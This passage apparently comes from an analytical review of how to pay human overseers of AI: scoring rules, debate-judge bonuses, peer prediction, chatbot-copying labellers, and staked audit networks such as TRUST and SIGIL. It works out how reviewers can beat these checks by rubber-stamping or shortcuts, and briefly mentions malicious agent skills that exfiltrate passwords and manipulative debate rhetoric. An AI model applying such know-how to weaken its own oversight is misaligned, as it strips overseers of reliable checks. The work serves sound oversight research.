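| A description of the procedure, without numbers | 24.5% | 27.8% |
| The chances of winning for each report, and a calculator that combined them | 32.5% | 39.8% |
| The chances of winning for each report, without the calculator | 41.5% | 52.8% |

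People who saw the chances of winning but had no calculator tended to move their reports towards 50%. This is tempting because it raises the chance of winning in one case by more than it lowers it in the other. If the true probability of red is 80%, reporting 70% instead lowers the chance of winning from 96% to 91% if the urn is red, but raises it from 36% to 51% if it is blue. The overall chance drops only from 84% to 83%. Participants with the calculator could work out this overall chance, and their false reports did not lean towards 50%. Participants' attitudes to risk didn't predict who would misreport. When people chose directly between these pairs of chances, without being asked for a belief, most still failed to pick the best pair.

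A fifth group started without numbers but after each round saw the chance of winning that their reports had given them. Their rate of false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two. The bias towards 50% also appeared when people had to work out a probability from balls drawn from the urn. Where the correct answer was moderately far from 50%, participants with full information reported exactly 50% in 11.6% of cases, compared with 2.9% for those without numbers. *Replication Report of “Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility”*, which uses the original data, confirms this bias.

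Small distortions in reported probabilities can be expensive for a principal. Under the quadratic rule at a scale of 5.9, a reviewer who believes an output has a 3% chance of a flaw but reports 12% loses only about 0.05 in expected pay. The higher report moves the output past the 10% threshold for a second check. About three-quarters of outputs belong in that 3% group, so the principal could end up paying for many unnecessary checks.

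Hiding the numbers gave better reports in the laboratory, but Danz and colleagues are uncomfortable with incentives that participants can't inspect. Hiding them is also unlikely to work for long with overseers who see their earnings every week. Payment can still improve reports, since the paper cites earlier studies in which proper rules did better than improper ones and than no payment. But a proof of incentive compatibility isn't enough to ensure that people report truthfully. Danz and colleagues suggest that, before adopting a rule, a principal could test whether people report more truthfully when they know the exact incentives, and whether most people choose the best option when they see the incentives alone.

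Participants in the experiment had no effortful work to do before reporting, so it can't show whether the binarised rule motivates careful review. If the principal needs only a decision, weighted bonuses for verdicts are cheaper and easier to explain. Exact probabilities are worth the extra cost mainly when the principal will combine several reports or apply different thresholds to different outputs.

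### How oversight experiments have paid their judges

In *AI debate*, which Geoffrey Irving and others proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge decides between them. In experiments, human judges act as overseers and often state their confidence as well as a verdict. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, paid judges $4.50 for about 15 minutes, plus $0.50 if they identified the culprit in a detective story. The bonus depended on the verdict, and judges rated their confidence separately on a seven-point scale.

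This bonus gave judges little reason to read closely. A judge who guessed between the two suspects would win it half the time, so even one who read and was right 75% of the time would earn only about 12 cents more on average. The researchers controlled effort by setting a minimum viewing time for each turn of the debate and excluding the 31 of 400 people who failed a check on the story or read too fast. Among the remaining 369, manipulative rhetoric still shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it.

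Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, collected 507 human judgments, with confidence rated from 0 to 100. Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before a debate to 57.6% after it, and highly confident judgments after the debate were more reliable. The researchers varied the type of judge, how they asked about prior beliefs, and the claims under debate, but not pay.

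*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) uses the quadratic rule to measure judges' calibration as an average squared error. Lower is better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. Debate lowered the error from 0.272 to 0.231, while hearing a single AI argue for one answer raised it from 0.266 to 0.335.

Related experiments on human judgement and AI have used several kinds of bonus:

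- *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) asked people for the probability that a blood cell was of a particular type. Their answers determined their chance of a bonus, which 77% won. The instructions explained the rule only in words, much like the descriptions that worked fairly well for Danz and colleagues, though participants saw their chance of a bonus after every 50 trials.
- *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) offered up to $3 for stated confidence, on top of a $2 base payment, with a mechanism modelled on the one Danz and colleagues studied. Participants averaged 70% confidence and 66% accuracy.
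- *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) paid $6 for 160 rounds of judgements with AI advice, plus a possible $6 that depended on one randomly chosen decision.
- *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) studied people's confidence in themselves but tied its bonus to accuracy, with $2 for each of three stages in which a participant was right more than 90% of the time.

No debate experiment appears to have deliberately varied judges' pay, which makes mixed results harder to interpret. Carro and colleagues recount that short debates failed to help judges in experiments from 2022. They also recount that in 2023 debate worked better than consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer, when the debaters could see a text hidden from the judge. The difference in access to the text may explain the different results, but so might a difference in how hard the judges tried. To separate these explanations,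 researchers would have to run the same debates with different bonuses and measure judges' accuracy and reading time.

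## Paying by agreement with other overseers

Gold questions, spot checks and scoring rules all need a right answer to check reports against. If nobody knows the answer, or an expert's answer costs too much, the principal can give the same item to two overseers and pay each based on how their reports compare. Economists and computer scientists call this *peer prediction*. Its simplest form is *output agreement*, which pays both overseers when their reports match.

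As calculated earlier, a careful reviewer in the running example matches a careful colleague on 82% of outputs, and a rubber-stamper matches one on 74%. A reviewer with a careful colleague therefore recovers the 0.50 cost of checking an item if each match pays at least 6.25 (0.50 / 0.08). At that rate, two careful reviewers each keep 4.63 per item after the cost of effort, but two rubber-stampers each keep 6.25 because they always agree. Schemes that take deposits from reviewers who disagree with the majority have the same weakness.

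When the AI under review improves, careful work stops being an equilibrium. If 95% of outputs are fine, a careful reviewer approves 86% of them. A colleague who approves everything therefore matches that reviewer 86% of the time, while one who works carefully matches only 82% of the time. Even a reviewer who has seen a flaw has reason to approve the output anyway, because a careful colleague has only a 36% chance of rejecting it.

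The *peer truth serum* deals with this by dividing the payment for a match by how common the answer is. In *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, Zhang and colleagues describe it as a generalisation of output agreement that needs a weaker assumption. With two possible answers, the assumption is only that a colleague is more likely than usual to reject when the reviewer has seen a flaw. In the example, that likelihood is 36%, compared with 14% across all reports, so reporting the flaw pays the reviewer best.

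### Subtracting the agreement that takes no effort

*Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (Dasgupta and Ghosh, 2013) proposed a correction that many later schemes build on. Each overseer handles several items. When two of them share an item, each scores 1 if their reports on it match. The principal then compares one other report from each, on two different items, and deducts 1 from each score if those match. Reports on unrelated items match only because of people's general habits, such as approving most things, so the deduction cancels what those habits add to the score.

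A careful reviewer approves 90% of the fine outputs and 10% of the flawed ones, or 74% of all outputs (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1). Two careful reviewers match 82% of the time on a shared output and 61.5% of the time on unrelated ones (0.74 × 0.74 + 0.26 × 0.26), so their average score is about 0.82 − 0.615 = 0.205. Two reviewers who approve everything always match on both shared and unrelated outputs, so they score 0. One such reviewer paired with a careful one matches 74% of the time on both, so they also score 0 on average.

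Each point must be worth at least 2.44 (0.50 / 0.205) to cover the effort cost of 0.50. The score is sometimes −1, so a principal who can't impose fines has to add one point to the score for every item. A careful reviewer then earns 2.94 per item on average, compared with 4.50 under the simple bonus for correct verdicts.

If a share P of outputs is fine and careful reviewers are right with probability p, their average score is

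2(2p − 1)²P(1 − P).

The score shrinks as errors become rare. When 95% of outputs are fine, the score is 0.061 and a point must be worth about 8.20. When 99% are fine, the score is 0.013 and a point must be worth about 39. Planting errors in half the items would raise the score to 0.32, and a point would then need to be worth only about 1.56.

The theorem behind the scheme assumes that every item is either good or bad, with some uncertainty about which. Overseers who make an effort are right more than half the time, though some may be better than others, and those who make no effort do no better than chance. They don't know whose reports the principal will compare with theirs, and they expect equally skilled colleagues on every item. Each report must also count equally often in the deductions. Under these conditions, if each point is worth enough money, it is a Nash equilibrium for everyone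 to examine every item and report honestly. If overseers can't tell items apart before examining them, no other equilibrium pays anyone more.

The scheme still has other equilibria. If everyone else rubber-stamps, a lone careful reviewer scores 0 and wastes 0.50 of effort. Rubber-stamping is therefore still stable, although it no longer pays better than honesty. Everyone could also examine the items and report the opposite of what they found, which pays as much as honesty. Dasgupta and Ghosh think this is unlikely because it is unnatural and risky.

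They also prove that a few trusted overseers can eliminate the lazy equilibria, even if the principal doesn't know who they are. However few there are, care becomes worthwhile if each point is worth enough, but the value required may be very large. If 1% of colleagues are careful and the rest rubber-stamp, care raises a reviewer's average score by only 0.002, so each point has to be worth 244 instead of 2.44.

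### Using what overseers expect of each other

Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser introduced peer prediction in 2005. Their method treats a report as a prediction of what a colleague will report, and pays for it according to a proper scoring rule. The principal has to know how one overseer's observations relate to another's. In the running example, a reviewer who sees a flaw should expect a 65% chance that a careful colleague will reject the output, and a reviewer who sees none should expect a 12% chance. The reviewer only clicks "approve" or "reject", and the principal converts the click into the matching prediction and scores it against the colleague's report.

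Under the quadratic rule, a reviewer who has seen a flaw expects to score 0.77 by rejecting and 0.49 by approving. According to *Learning and Strongly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2020), this was the first method to make honesty a strict equilibrium, where a reviewer who alone departs from honesty expects to earn less, without checking any answers. But if everyone approves everything, each reviewer scores 0.985, compared with an average of 0.86 for honest work. A later modification makes the honest equilibrium pay more than any other, though the principal still needs to know fully how reviewers' observations relate.

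Dražen Prelec's *Bayesian truth serum* (2004) removes that requirement by asking each person for their own answer and a prediction of how everyone else will answer. An answer earns more if it is more common than people predicted. Suppose 90% of careful reviewers reject a flawed output, but on average they predict that only about 60% will. Rejection is then "surprisingly common" and pays well. If 10% reject a good output and the average prediction is 17%, rejection pays badly.

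Under Prelec's method, honesty is the equilibrium that pays most, but this is guaranteed only as the number of people answering each question grows without limit. Dasgupta and Ghosh point out that this is impractical when every answer costs money. A *robust* version by Jens Witkowski and David Parkes works with small groups, but if everyone gives the same answer, they all receive the highest possible payment. These methods were designed to reward people for revealing an opinion they already hold, for example about a hotel they have stayed in, but a reviewer also needs a reason to form an opinion.

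The *correlated agreement* mechanism extends Dasgupta and Ghosh's idea to questions with more than two possible answers. Suppose labellers rate items from 1 to 5. If one gives an item a 4 and another gives it a 5, they have probably read it with similar care, but exact matching would pay them nothing. The mechanism counts a pair of ratings as agreement if it occurs more often when two labellers rate the same item than when they rate different items. Labellers gain a point for agreement on a shared item and lose one for agreement on unrelated items.

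The principal must know which pairs of ratings go together, or estimate this from reports on many items. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, which introduced the mechanism, proves that no equilibrium pays more than honesty and that reporting without looking at the items pays strictly less. But the mechanism doesn't always pay strictly more for honesty than for other strategies that depend on what the labeller saw. *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (2021) shows that it does if no two ratings go together with exactly the same set of ratings. If 4 and 5 both go with 4 and 5 and with nothing else, a labeller who believes an answer deserves a 4 loses no money by giving it a 5.

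### Agreement on the wrong thing

Most of these guarantees apply to groups that either examine the items or report without looking at them. But reviewers can also coordinate on something they notice at a glance. Suppose half the outputs are long, length is unrelated to flaws, and all reviewers reject the long ones. The table shows the average scores per item in the running example, without subtracting anything for effort, which only the careful reviewers put in.

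| Scoring method | Both careful | One rubber-stamps, colleague is careful | Everyone rubber-stamps | Everyone rejects long outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output agreement | 0.82 | 0.74 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Peer truth serum | 1.53 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, quadratic rule | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.985 | 0.93 |
| Dasgupta and Ghosh | 0.205 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

The deduction in Dasgupta and Ghosh's scheme removes the reward for approving everything, but not the reward for judging by length. Reviewers who all judge by length agree on every shared output and on only half of the unrelated ones, so they score more than twice as much as careful reviewers.

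Pay based on reports alone can't rule out such shortcuts, as Gao and colleagues proved, because a quick glance may happen to produce the same pattern of reports as careful reading. Both must then earn the same pay, and the glance takes less effort.

The experiments that Gao and colleagues cite give mixed results on whether people find such shortcuts. In three studies, published between 2011 and 2014, participants reported truthfully. In a fourth, *Trick or Treat* by Gao, Mao, Chen and Adams (2014), participants colluded on equilibria that carried no information. One of the three favourable studies used truth-telling incentives in a survey about questionable research practices. Respondents already knew their own answers, so the study's success is weak evidence that peer scores can make reviewers read carefully.

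### Do peer scores reduce the need for checks?

A principal who can afford a few expert checks could score the checked reports against the expert's judgment and the rest by peer prediction, which compares them with other overseers' reports. Alternatively, the principal could still score the checked reports this way but pay a fixed amount for each of the others. Gao and colleagues compare how many checks each scheme needs and conclude that peer prediction "makes things worse".

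Peer scores strengthen whatever convention a group has adopted. Suppose instead that the principal uses Dasgupta and Ghosh's method to score some reports against an expert who is always right, and pays a fixed amount for the rest. In the running example, a careful reviewer scores 0.256 on a checked item, and one who judges by length scores 0. If each point is worth 10, care earns an extra 2.56 on each checked item and nothing extra on the others. The principal therefore has to check about 20% of items to cover the effort cost of 0.50, and honest, careful work then pays best whatever colleagues do.

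If unchecked items earn peer scores instead, reviewers who all judge by length receive 5 for each unchecked item, while careful reviewers receive about 2.05. The group is better off being honest only when the principal checks about 63% of items. If everyone else judges by length, a single reviewer is better off being honest only when the principal checks about 73%. Gao and colleagues prove that using peer scores for unchecked items never reduces the number of checks needed if the peer scheme meets a certain condition. In their setting, every general-purpose peer scheme they knew of meets it.

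They assume that effort is all-or-nothing and that the principal doesn't mind how much the rewards cost, as when teachers award marks. They also hold the hybrid to a demanding standard, that honesty must be the best equilibrium for everyone. If reviewers already work honestly, peer scores can keep them doing so without any checks. In the example, care earns 2.05 and costs 0.50.

In *Spot Check Equivalence*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue that their results "refute, or at least qualify" the claim that peer prediction makes things worse. They measure a peer scheme by the share of items an idealised spot-checker would have to check to get the same effort for the same total pay. In their simulation, 50 workers each label 50 items, five workers label each item, and pay depends on how many colleagues a worker outranks. The workers' accuracy comes from real labelling data. When everyone makes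 60% of the maximum effort, output agreement and the peer truth serum do better than checking 60% of items, and correlated agreement does slightly worse than checking half.

Both papers can be right, because they start from different situations. Xu and colleagues assume that workers report what they see and all make the same effort, then ask what it costs to keep them doing so. They don't consider a group that has settled on a shortcut. Each of their items has four possible answers, each correct between about 20% and 32% of the time, and a worker who makes no effort picks one at random. Lazy workers therefore seldom agree by accident, which helps output agreement. Output agreement would do much worse with reviewers who approve or reject outputs that are mostly fine.

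Dasgupta and Ghosh dismissed random checks as "very wasteful of effort" at the scale needed, though they left out the formal argument. The comparison depends heavily on the cost of an expert's answer. If it is 5, checking 20% of items costs 1.00 per item, while a second reviewer can be paid as little as 0.50 for the effort. A principal who already sends every item to several people can compare their answers at almost no extra cost.

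Another possibility is to choose which items to check after seeing the reports. Gao and colleagues suggest that this might catch shared shortcuts more efficiently. *Report-Sensitive Spot-Checking in Peer-Grading Systems* (2019) develops such rules for students who grade each other's work, where the chance that a teaching assistant checks a report depends on how many students gave the same one. Such rules must ensure that overseers can't gain by changing their reports to avoid a check.

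### Passing accuracy estimates from person to person

Some hybrid schemes use peers so that a few trusted answers can help check many people. In a scheme by Luca de Alfaro and others, a teacher checks a small top group, whose answers are used to check the next group, and so on down the levels. Honesty is then the only equilibrium. But everyone has to know their level, and people at lower levels face less accurate checks.

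*Deep Bayesian Trust* (Goel and Faltings, 2019) avoids both problems by correcting for the checkers' own errors. A few reviewers answer gold questions, which show how often each is right about fine outputs and how often about flawed ones. They also review new outputs, and the principal gives some of these to a second group.

Suppose a reviewer in the first group is right 90% of the time. Of the outputs this reviewer rejects, 69% are flawed, and of those the reviewer approves, 3% are flawed. A colleague in the second group reviews the same outputs and rejects 65% of the first set and 12% of the second. If x is the colleague's chance of rejecting a flawed output and y the chance of rejecting a fine one, then

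0.69x + 0.31y = 0.65 and 0.03x + 0.97y = 0.12,

which gives x ≈ 0.9 and y ≈ 0.1. The colleague is therefore right about 90% of the time on both flawed and fine outputs. The principal can now use the colleague's answers on other outputs to assess a third group.

Pay is proportional to a reviewer's accuracy on fine outputs plus their accuracy on flawed ones, minus 1. A careful reviewer who is right about 90% of each scores 0.8 (0.9 + 0.9 − 1). Someone who approves everything is right about all the fine outputs and none of the flawed ones, so they score 0. A careful reviewer who reverses every verdict scores −0.8. The score doesn't depend on how good the comparison colleague is, whereas in Dasgupta and Ghosh's scheme a reviewer with a careless partner loses money. The principal doesn't use a reviewer's answers to assess anyone else if they carry no information, as when the reviewer approves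 everything.

Goel and Faltings prove that honest, careful work is the best strategy whatever other people do. This is stronger than the equilibrium guarantees of pure peer prediction. The payment also doesn't have to grow as gold questions become rarer. The proof assumes that people use the same strategy on every item in a batch and, when there are two possible answers, that they are right more than half the time on each type of item. It also assumes that colleagues share a very large number of items and make independent errors.

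In simulations, 30 shared items were enough to separate honest workers from the others. Thirty gold questions given to five workers could support payments to further groups of 25, 125 and 625. The simulated workers chose at random between answering honestly, ignoring the item and reversing their answers, so the scheme didn't depend on most people being honest. In a preliminary study on Amazon Mechanical Turk, people under the scheme spent more time on hard yes-or-no questions about language and answered them more accurately. But if everyone rubber-stamps, nobody's answers can be used to assess the next group, and the principal has to give gold questions to all of them.

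The weak point is the assumption that reviewers make errors independently. Suppose two reviewers copy their verdicts from the same chatbot, which is right 88% of the time. If the principal knows the first reviewer's accuracy and uses it to assess the second, their perfect agreement makes the second appear more than 100% accurate. The second reviewer's score would be about 1.63. Capping each accuracy at 100% would still leave a score of 1.00, compared with 0.80 for a careful reviewer.

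### Preference labels and copied answers

Peer prediction is harder to apply to the labels that developers use to train AI systems, because careful people often disagree about those labels and labellers can easily get them from a language model.

Peer scores, like expert checks, reward effort less when the choice between two AI answers is close. Suppose the answers appear in random order. If attentive labellers choose the better-liked answer 60% of the time, they score only 0.02 on average under Dasgupta and Ghosh's scheme, so a point must be worth 25 to cover an effort cost of 0.50. If they choose it 95% of the time, they score 0.405 on average, and a point worth 1.23 is enough.

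Manyika and colleagues propose a peer scheme for this kind of data, called *Acyclic Peer Agreement*, with assumptions that match those developers make when they train reward models. They define three properties it should have: *uninformed equilibrium incompatibility*, *ω-Bayes-Nash incentive compatibility* and *effort competitiveness*. The names suggest that a group shouldn't be able to settle on guessing, that honesty should be each labeller's best response to honest colleagues, and that effort should be worth making. They don't have a proof yet, so nobody can say how large the payments would need to be or which equilibria would remain.

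Copying from a language model is a more serious version of the length problem, because the shared answers are often right. In the running example, two reviewers who copy the same chatbot each score 0.396 under Dasgupta and Ghosh's scheme, nearly twice as much as careful reviewers. A reviewer who copies while colleagues work honestly scores 0.195, compared with 0.205 for careful work. Because that difference is so small, careful work would be worth the effort only if each point paid at least about 49.

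*Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a correction in which the principal has a language model label the same items, then groups them by the model's label. A worker gains a point when their answer agrees with a colleague's on a shared item, and loses one when it agrees with the colleague's answer to a different item from the same group. With more than two possible answers, "agreeing" has the same broad meaning as in correlated agreement.

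If the principal uses the same chatbot as the copiers and gets identical verdicts, the copiers score 0. Among outputs the chatbot approved, they always say "approve", so they match a colleague as often on unrelated outputs as on shared ones. Careful reviewers still earn points because they notice flaws the chatbot missed and clear outputs it wrongly rejected. Their average score falls from 0.205 to 0.109, and a point has to be worth at least 4.58. The scheme thus pays people only for what they add to the chatbot's judgement.

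A model may give different answers when asked again, and workers may use other models. If the principal's labels account for almost everything that copied answers have in common with each other and with the truth, no strategy can beat honesty by more than a small amount. A weaker condition rules out simple cheating, where workers examine some items and copy or guess on the rest. Once items are grouped by the principal's labels, two honest workers' answers must still have more in common than those of two copiers, or of a copier and an honest worker.

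Zhang and colleagues tested both conditions with five language models on 3,459 social media comments, which workers had labelled as hateful, offensive or toxic, and on 10,461 pairs of AI answers with human preferences. The strong condition generally failed, but the weaker one held when the principal and the copiers used the same model. On the preference data, GPT-4's labels had more in common with human labels than two experts' labels had with each other. This no longer held once the researchers accounted for a second set of GPT-4 labels.

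They then replaced some of the real workers with simulated cheats. Up to 20% copied GPT-4, up to 20% answered at random, and up to 20% usually gave the most common answer. The table shows the chance that a randomly chosen real worker scored higher than a randomly chosen cheat, where 0.50 is no better than a coin toss.

| Data | Output agreement | Correlated agreement | Correlated agreement, grouped by the principal's model labels |
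|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful comments | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Offensive comments | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Toxic comments | 0.60 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Preferences between AI answers | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.85 |

The correction makes little difference on the comments but a large one on the preferences. In the worst tenth of mixtures of cheats on the preference data, ordinary correlated agreement scored 0.43 or below, so it tended to rank cheats above real workers. The equivalent cutoff for the corrected score was 0.77. Labelling half the items with a model was usually enough to beat the uncorrected version. If the principal is unsure which model the copiers use, it can score workers against several models and keep the lowest score.

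These figures measure how well the score identifies cheats, and nobody's pay in the experiment depended on it. Some of the "real" workers may also have cheated, which would make the method look worse than it is. But even at 0.85, a cheat would outscore a genuine worker in about one in seven comparisons, so a principal who withheld pay from everyone with a low score would penalise many honest people. When there were few copiers, or they used many different models, older statistical methods that estimate each worker's accuracy from the whole set of answers also did well.

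The experiment used older models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and careful people can add less when the model is better. In the running example, if the chatbot were right 97% of the time instead of 88%, a careful reviewer's corrected score would fall from 0.109 to 0.035, and a point would have to be worth about 14 to pay for the same effort. Zhang and colleagues also warn that once models clearly surpass people at a task, any remaining agreement between human labels that the model's answers don't account for may come from shared mistakes, which the scheme would pay for.

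## Deposits, slashing and reputation in decentralised AI audits

As described earlier, a principal who holds auditors' deposits can profit by calling correct verdicts wrong. Decentralised audit schemes try to solve this by having a program on a blockchain (a shared record that no single party can alter) hold each auditor's deposit, called a *stake*. The program pays for votes that turn out right and takes part of the stake for votes that turn out wrong, which is called *slashing*. Auditors no longer have to trust an employer with their money, but someone, usually the other auditors, still has to decide which votes were wrong.

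### How TRUST runs an audit

*TRUST*, published by Huang and colleagues in October 2025, describes a system for checking the reasoning that AI models write down on the way to an answer. A company or customer submits this reasoning, called a *trace*. Language models split it into segments and arrange them in five levels, from the overall goal down to single calculations. Programs check the calculations, people check the most complex parts, and language models check the rest. Each auditor sees only some of the segments, so nobody can reconstruct a company's full trace and use it to copy the model.

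Auditors vote in two stages, a procedure known as *commit-reveal voting*. Each auditor first combines their vote with a secret random number and publishes a scrambled version of the two. Once everyone has done so, they publish the vote and the number, and anyone can check that these match the scrambled version. Without the random number, an onlooker could scramble "approve" and "reject" and see which one matched. The procedure stops auditors from waiting to see which side is ahead and copying it, but not from agreeing on a vote beforehand or pasting the segment into the same chatbot.

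A segment's verdict depends on how many auditors vote each way, and a weighted total of the segments decides the verdict on the trace. In the paper's illustrations, honest human auditors are wrong 30% of the time, and one human auditor in ten is malicious and always votes wrong, so a randomly chosen human vote is right 63% of the time (0.9 × 0.7). If five people vote and three votes decide the verdict, the panel is right about 73% of the time.

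Each human auditor has a reputation r between 0 and 1. After every vote, r becomes (1 − γ)r + γ if the vote was right and (1 − γ)r if it was wrong, where γ sets how quickly reputation changes. A right vote earns R. A wrong vote costs P if the auditor is slashed, and otherwise earns nothing. The probability of slashing is

p(r) = p_min + (p_max − p_min)(1 − r),

so it rises from p_min for an auditor with a perfect reputation to p_max for one with none.

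### The Safety-Profitability theorem

Huang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the panel rarely reaches a wrong verdict, honest auditors almost certainly make money and malicious ones almost certainly lose it. The first result requires large enough panels and suitable pass marks. The other two require

R > εPp_max/(1 − ε) and p_min ≥ δ/(1 − α), with α = Pp_max/(R + Pp_max).

Here ε is an honest auditor's error rate, and δ is the average loss that the designer wants to impose on a malicious auditor, as a fraction of P. An honest auditor then expects at least

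μ = (1 − ε)R − εPp_max

per segment. If the auditor votes on an average of n segments, the chance of ending without a profit is at most exp[−nμ²/(2σ² + 2Rμ/3)], where σ² is an upper limit on the variance of the payoff from one segment. A malicious auditor loses at least δP per segment on average.

In the paper's example, the reward R is 6, the penalty P is 8, the honest auditor's error rate ε is 0.30, and the slashing probability is between 0.2 and 0.5. At the highest slashing probability, an honest auditor expects to earn 0.7 × 6 − 0.3 × 0.5 × 8 = 3.0 per segment, while a malicious auditor who is always wrong expects −0.5 × 8 = −4.0. Over 1,440 segments, or one a minute for 24 hours, the chance that the honest auditor makes no profit is below 10⁻⁸⁰, and the chance that the malicious one breaks even is below 10⁻²⁷.

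The example doesn't quite meet the theorem's conditions. With the paper's δ = 0.2, α is 0.4 and p_min must be at least 0.33, but the example sets p_min at 0.2. An auditor who is always wrong still takes the promised loss, because even at the lowest slashing probability they lose an expected 0.2 × 8 = 1.6 per segment, which equals δP.

### What lazy auditors would earn

A larger problem is that the theorem covers only honest auditors and auditors who always vote wrong. It also leaves out the effort of auditing, so it can't show whether someone who could skip the work would choose to do it. The table uses the paper's numbers to calculate payoffs for other strategies. These figures don't appear in the paper. They assume that 80% of segments are sound, within the range of 70% to 85% that Huang and colleagues give for language models.

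| Auditor | Right votes | Expected gain per segment at the highest slashing probability | Expected gain once reputation settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 70% | +3.0 | +3.5 |
| Flips a coin | 50% | +1.0 | +1.6 |
| Approves everything | 80% | +4.0 | +4.4 |
| Always wrong | 0% | −4.0 | −4.0 |

Anyone who is right more than 40% of the time makes money, even at the highest slashing probability. A coin-flipper therefore profits, and a rubber-stamper earns more than an honest auditor even before counting the effort of honest work. Reputation doesn't help, because on average it settles at an auditor's share of right votes, which is about 0.8 for the rubber-stamper and 0.7 for the honest auditor.

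A penalty above 12 would make coin-flipping unprofitable but still let honest auditors profit. At these accuracies, the payment window described earlier is empty, so no reward or penalty could make honest work pay better than approving everything. If honest auditors were right 90% of the time, they would earn 5.0 per segment, and careful work would pay as long as it cost less than 1.0.

Huang and colleagues describe a simulation in which random guessers lose money through repeated slashing. With the payoffs in their worked example, guessers would lose money only if they were right less than 40% of the time. The simulation may have used harsher payoffs, since its description lists error rates but no rewards or penalties.

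A corrupt auditor is also unlikely to vote wrong every time. It would do better to vote honestly on nearly everything and lie about the one segment that matters. If the auditor knows the right answer, the lie costs the reward of 6 plus the expected slashing. The total is 10 for an auditor with no reputation but only 7.60 for one with a perfect reputation, because the scheme slashes trusted auditors least often. The lie also lowers the auditor's reputation, which adds about 0.72 in later slashing if the auditor is otherwise wrong 30% of the time. Honest work earns at least 4,320 over the example's 1,440 segments, so one lie would hardly affect the auditor's income.

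All these payoffs also assume that the correct votes are known, but for most segments the best available evidence is the panel's verdict. Suppose the scheme pays auditors for matching the majority of a five-person panel. A careful auditor among careful colleagues matches the majority 75% of the time and earns about 3.5 per segment. An auditor who approves everything, working with the same colleagues, matches it 80% of the time and earns about 4.0. If all five approve everything, they always match and earn 6.0 each.

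### The proposed remedy and a later version

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that rubber-stamping is profitable, but expect it to remain so only until an auditor's reputation becomes critically low. They warn that if many auditors approve everything, the panel may pass nearly twice as many flawed segments. The increase can be larger than that. Five honest auditors who are each right 70% of the time pass 16% of flawed segments by majority vote. If two of the five approve everything, the panel catches a flaw only when the other three all spot it, so it passes 66%.

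Their remedy is to plant errors, called honeypots, at three levels of difficulty. Some are plain arithmetic contradictions, some are subtle slips such as a reversed sign, and some need specialist knowledge to spot, such as a drug that a patient shouldn't take. The system would also track how often each auditor approves segments. Honest auditors should approve fewer segments as the material gets harder, whereas a rubber-stamper's approval rate should stay almost constant.

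If the scheme pays for honeypots like any other segment, and honest auditors are right about 70% of them, one segment in eight has to be a honeypot before rubber-stamping pays no better than honest work, and half have to be before it loses money. A larger penalty for missing a honeypot would reduce these shares, but honest auditors would sometimes incur it too. Tracking approval rates costs less, but rubber-stampers who know about it can reject a few difficult-looking segments at random.

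In April 2026, Huang and colleagues published an expanded version, *TRUST: A Framework for Decentralized AI Service*, which makes honeypot results one of the grounds for slashing. It also extends the network to other jobs, including labelling training data for RLHF. But its summary of the theorem still compares honest auditors, who profit, with malicious ones, who lose. It doesn't claim that careful auditors earn more than lazy ones, which is the comparison that matters for effort.

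### What the experiments with TRUST measured

The main accuracy tests used language models as auditors. On 200 reasoning traces with known errors, TRUST was right 72.4% of the time, compared with 68.7% for a simple majority vote among the models. Huang and colleagues then simulated corruption by flipping up to 20% of the votes on segments. Their table shows TRUST's advantage narrowing as corruption increases, although they state that it widens. With 20% of votes flipped, TRUST scored 63.4% and majority voting 61.4%, and TRUST's results varied by 3.8 points between runs.

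In a smaller study with human auditors, 15 computer science PhD students audited reasoning on ten school-level maths problems. TRUST, which combined the students with programs and language models, reached an F1 score of 0.89, compared with 0.77 for a conventional audit by people alone. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and falls with both misses and false alarms. TRUST's stated probabilities were also more accurate, with an average squared error of 0.074 compared with 0.34. The 2026 version mentions 30 participants but reports the same scores for TRUST.

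The study compared ways of organising an audit but not rewards or penalties, so it provides no evidence that slashing makes people more careful. Splitting the traces well seems to have mattered most, since versions of TRUST that cut them at random or fixed lengths scored only 0.40.

### SIGIL's stakes and reputations

*Sealing the Audit-Runtime Gap for LLM Skills* (Shen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar scheme, called SIGIL, for *skills*, which are packages of instructions and tools that people add to AI agents. A malicious skill might contain an instruction to send the user's passwords to a stranger. At least five auditors examine each new skill with methods of their choice and vote "safe", "unsafe" or "abstain". The program approves the skill if "safe" receives at least 60% of the weighted votes.

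An auditor's vote counts in proportion to their reputation, which starts at 100 and can reach 1,000. A larger stake doesn't add weight, because a rich attacker could then buy control of the panel. An auditor who votes with the consensus earns the reference reward multiplied by their reputation/1000, less a fee, and one who votes against it loses twice the reference reward. Reputation rises by 15 after a good vote, falls by 30 after a bad one, and declines slowly over time. If a later review finds that an approved skill is malicious, the scheme slashes the stakes of everyone who voted "safe". The person who reported the skill gets 30% of the slashed money, the auditors who voted "unsafe" share 40%, and the scheme's treasury keeps the rest.

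Low starting reputations make it harder to take over panels with fake accounts. In a simulation, panels with 40% malicious auditors approved a malicious skill 0.84% of the time when newcomers started at a tenth of the maximum reputation, and 7.89% of the time when they started at four tenths. But a low starting reputation also disadvantages honest newcomers. They earn a tenth of the reference reward for voting with the consensus and lose twice the reference reward for voting against it, so they have to match the consensus 95% of the time to break even.

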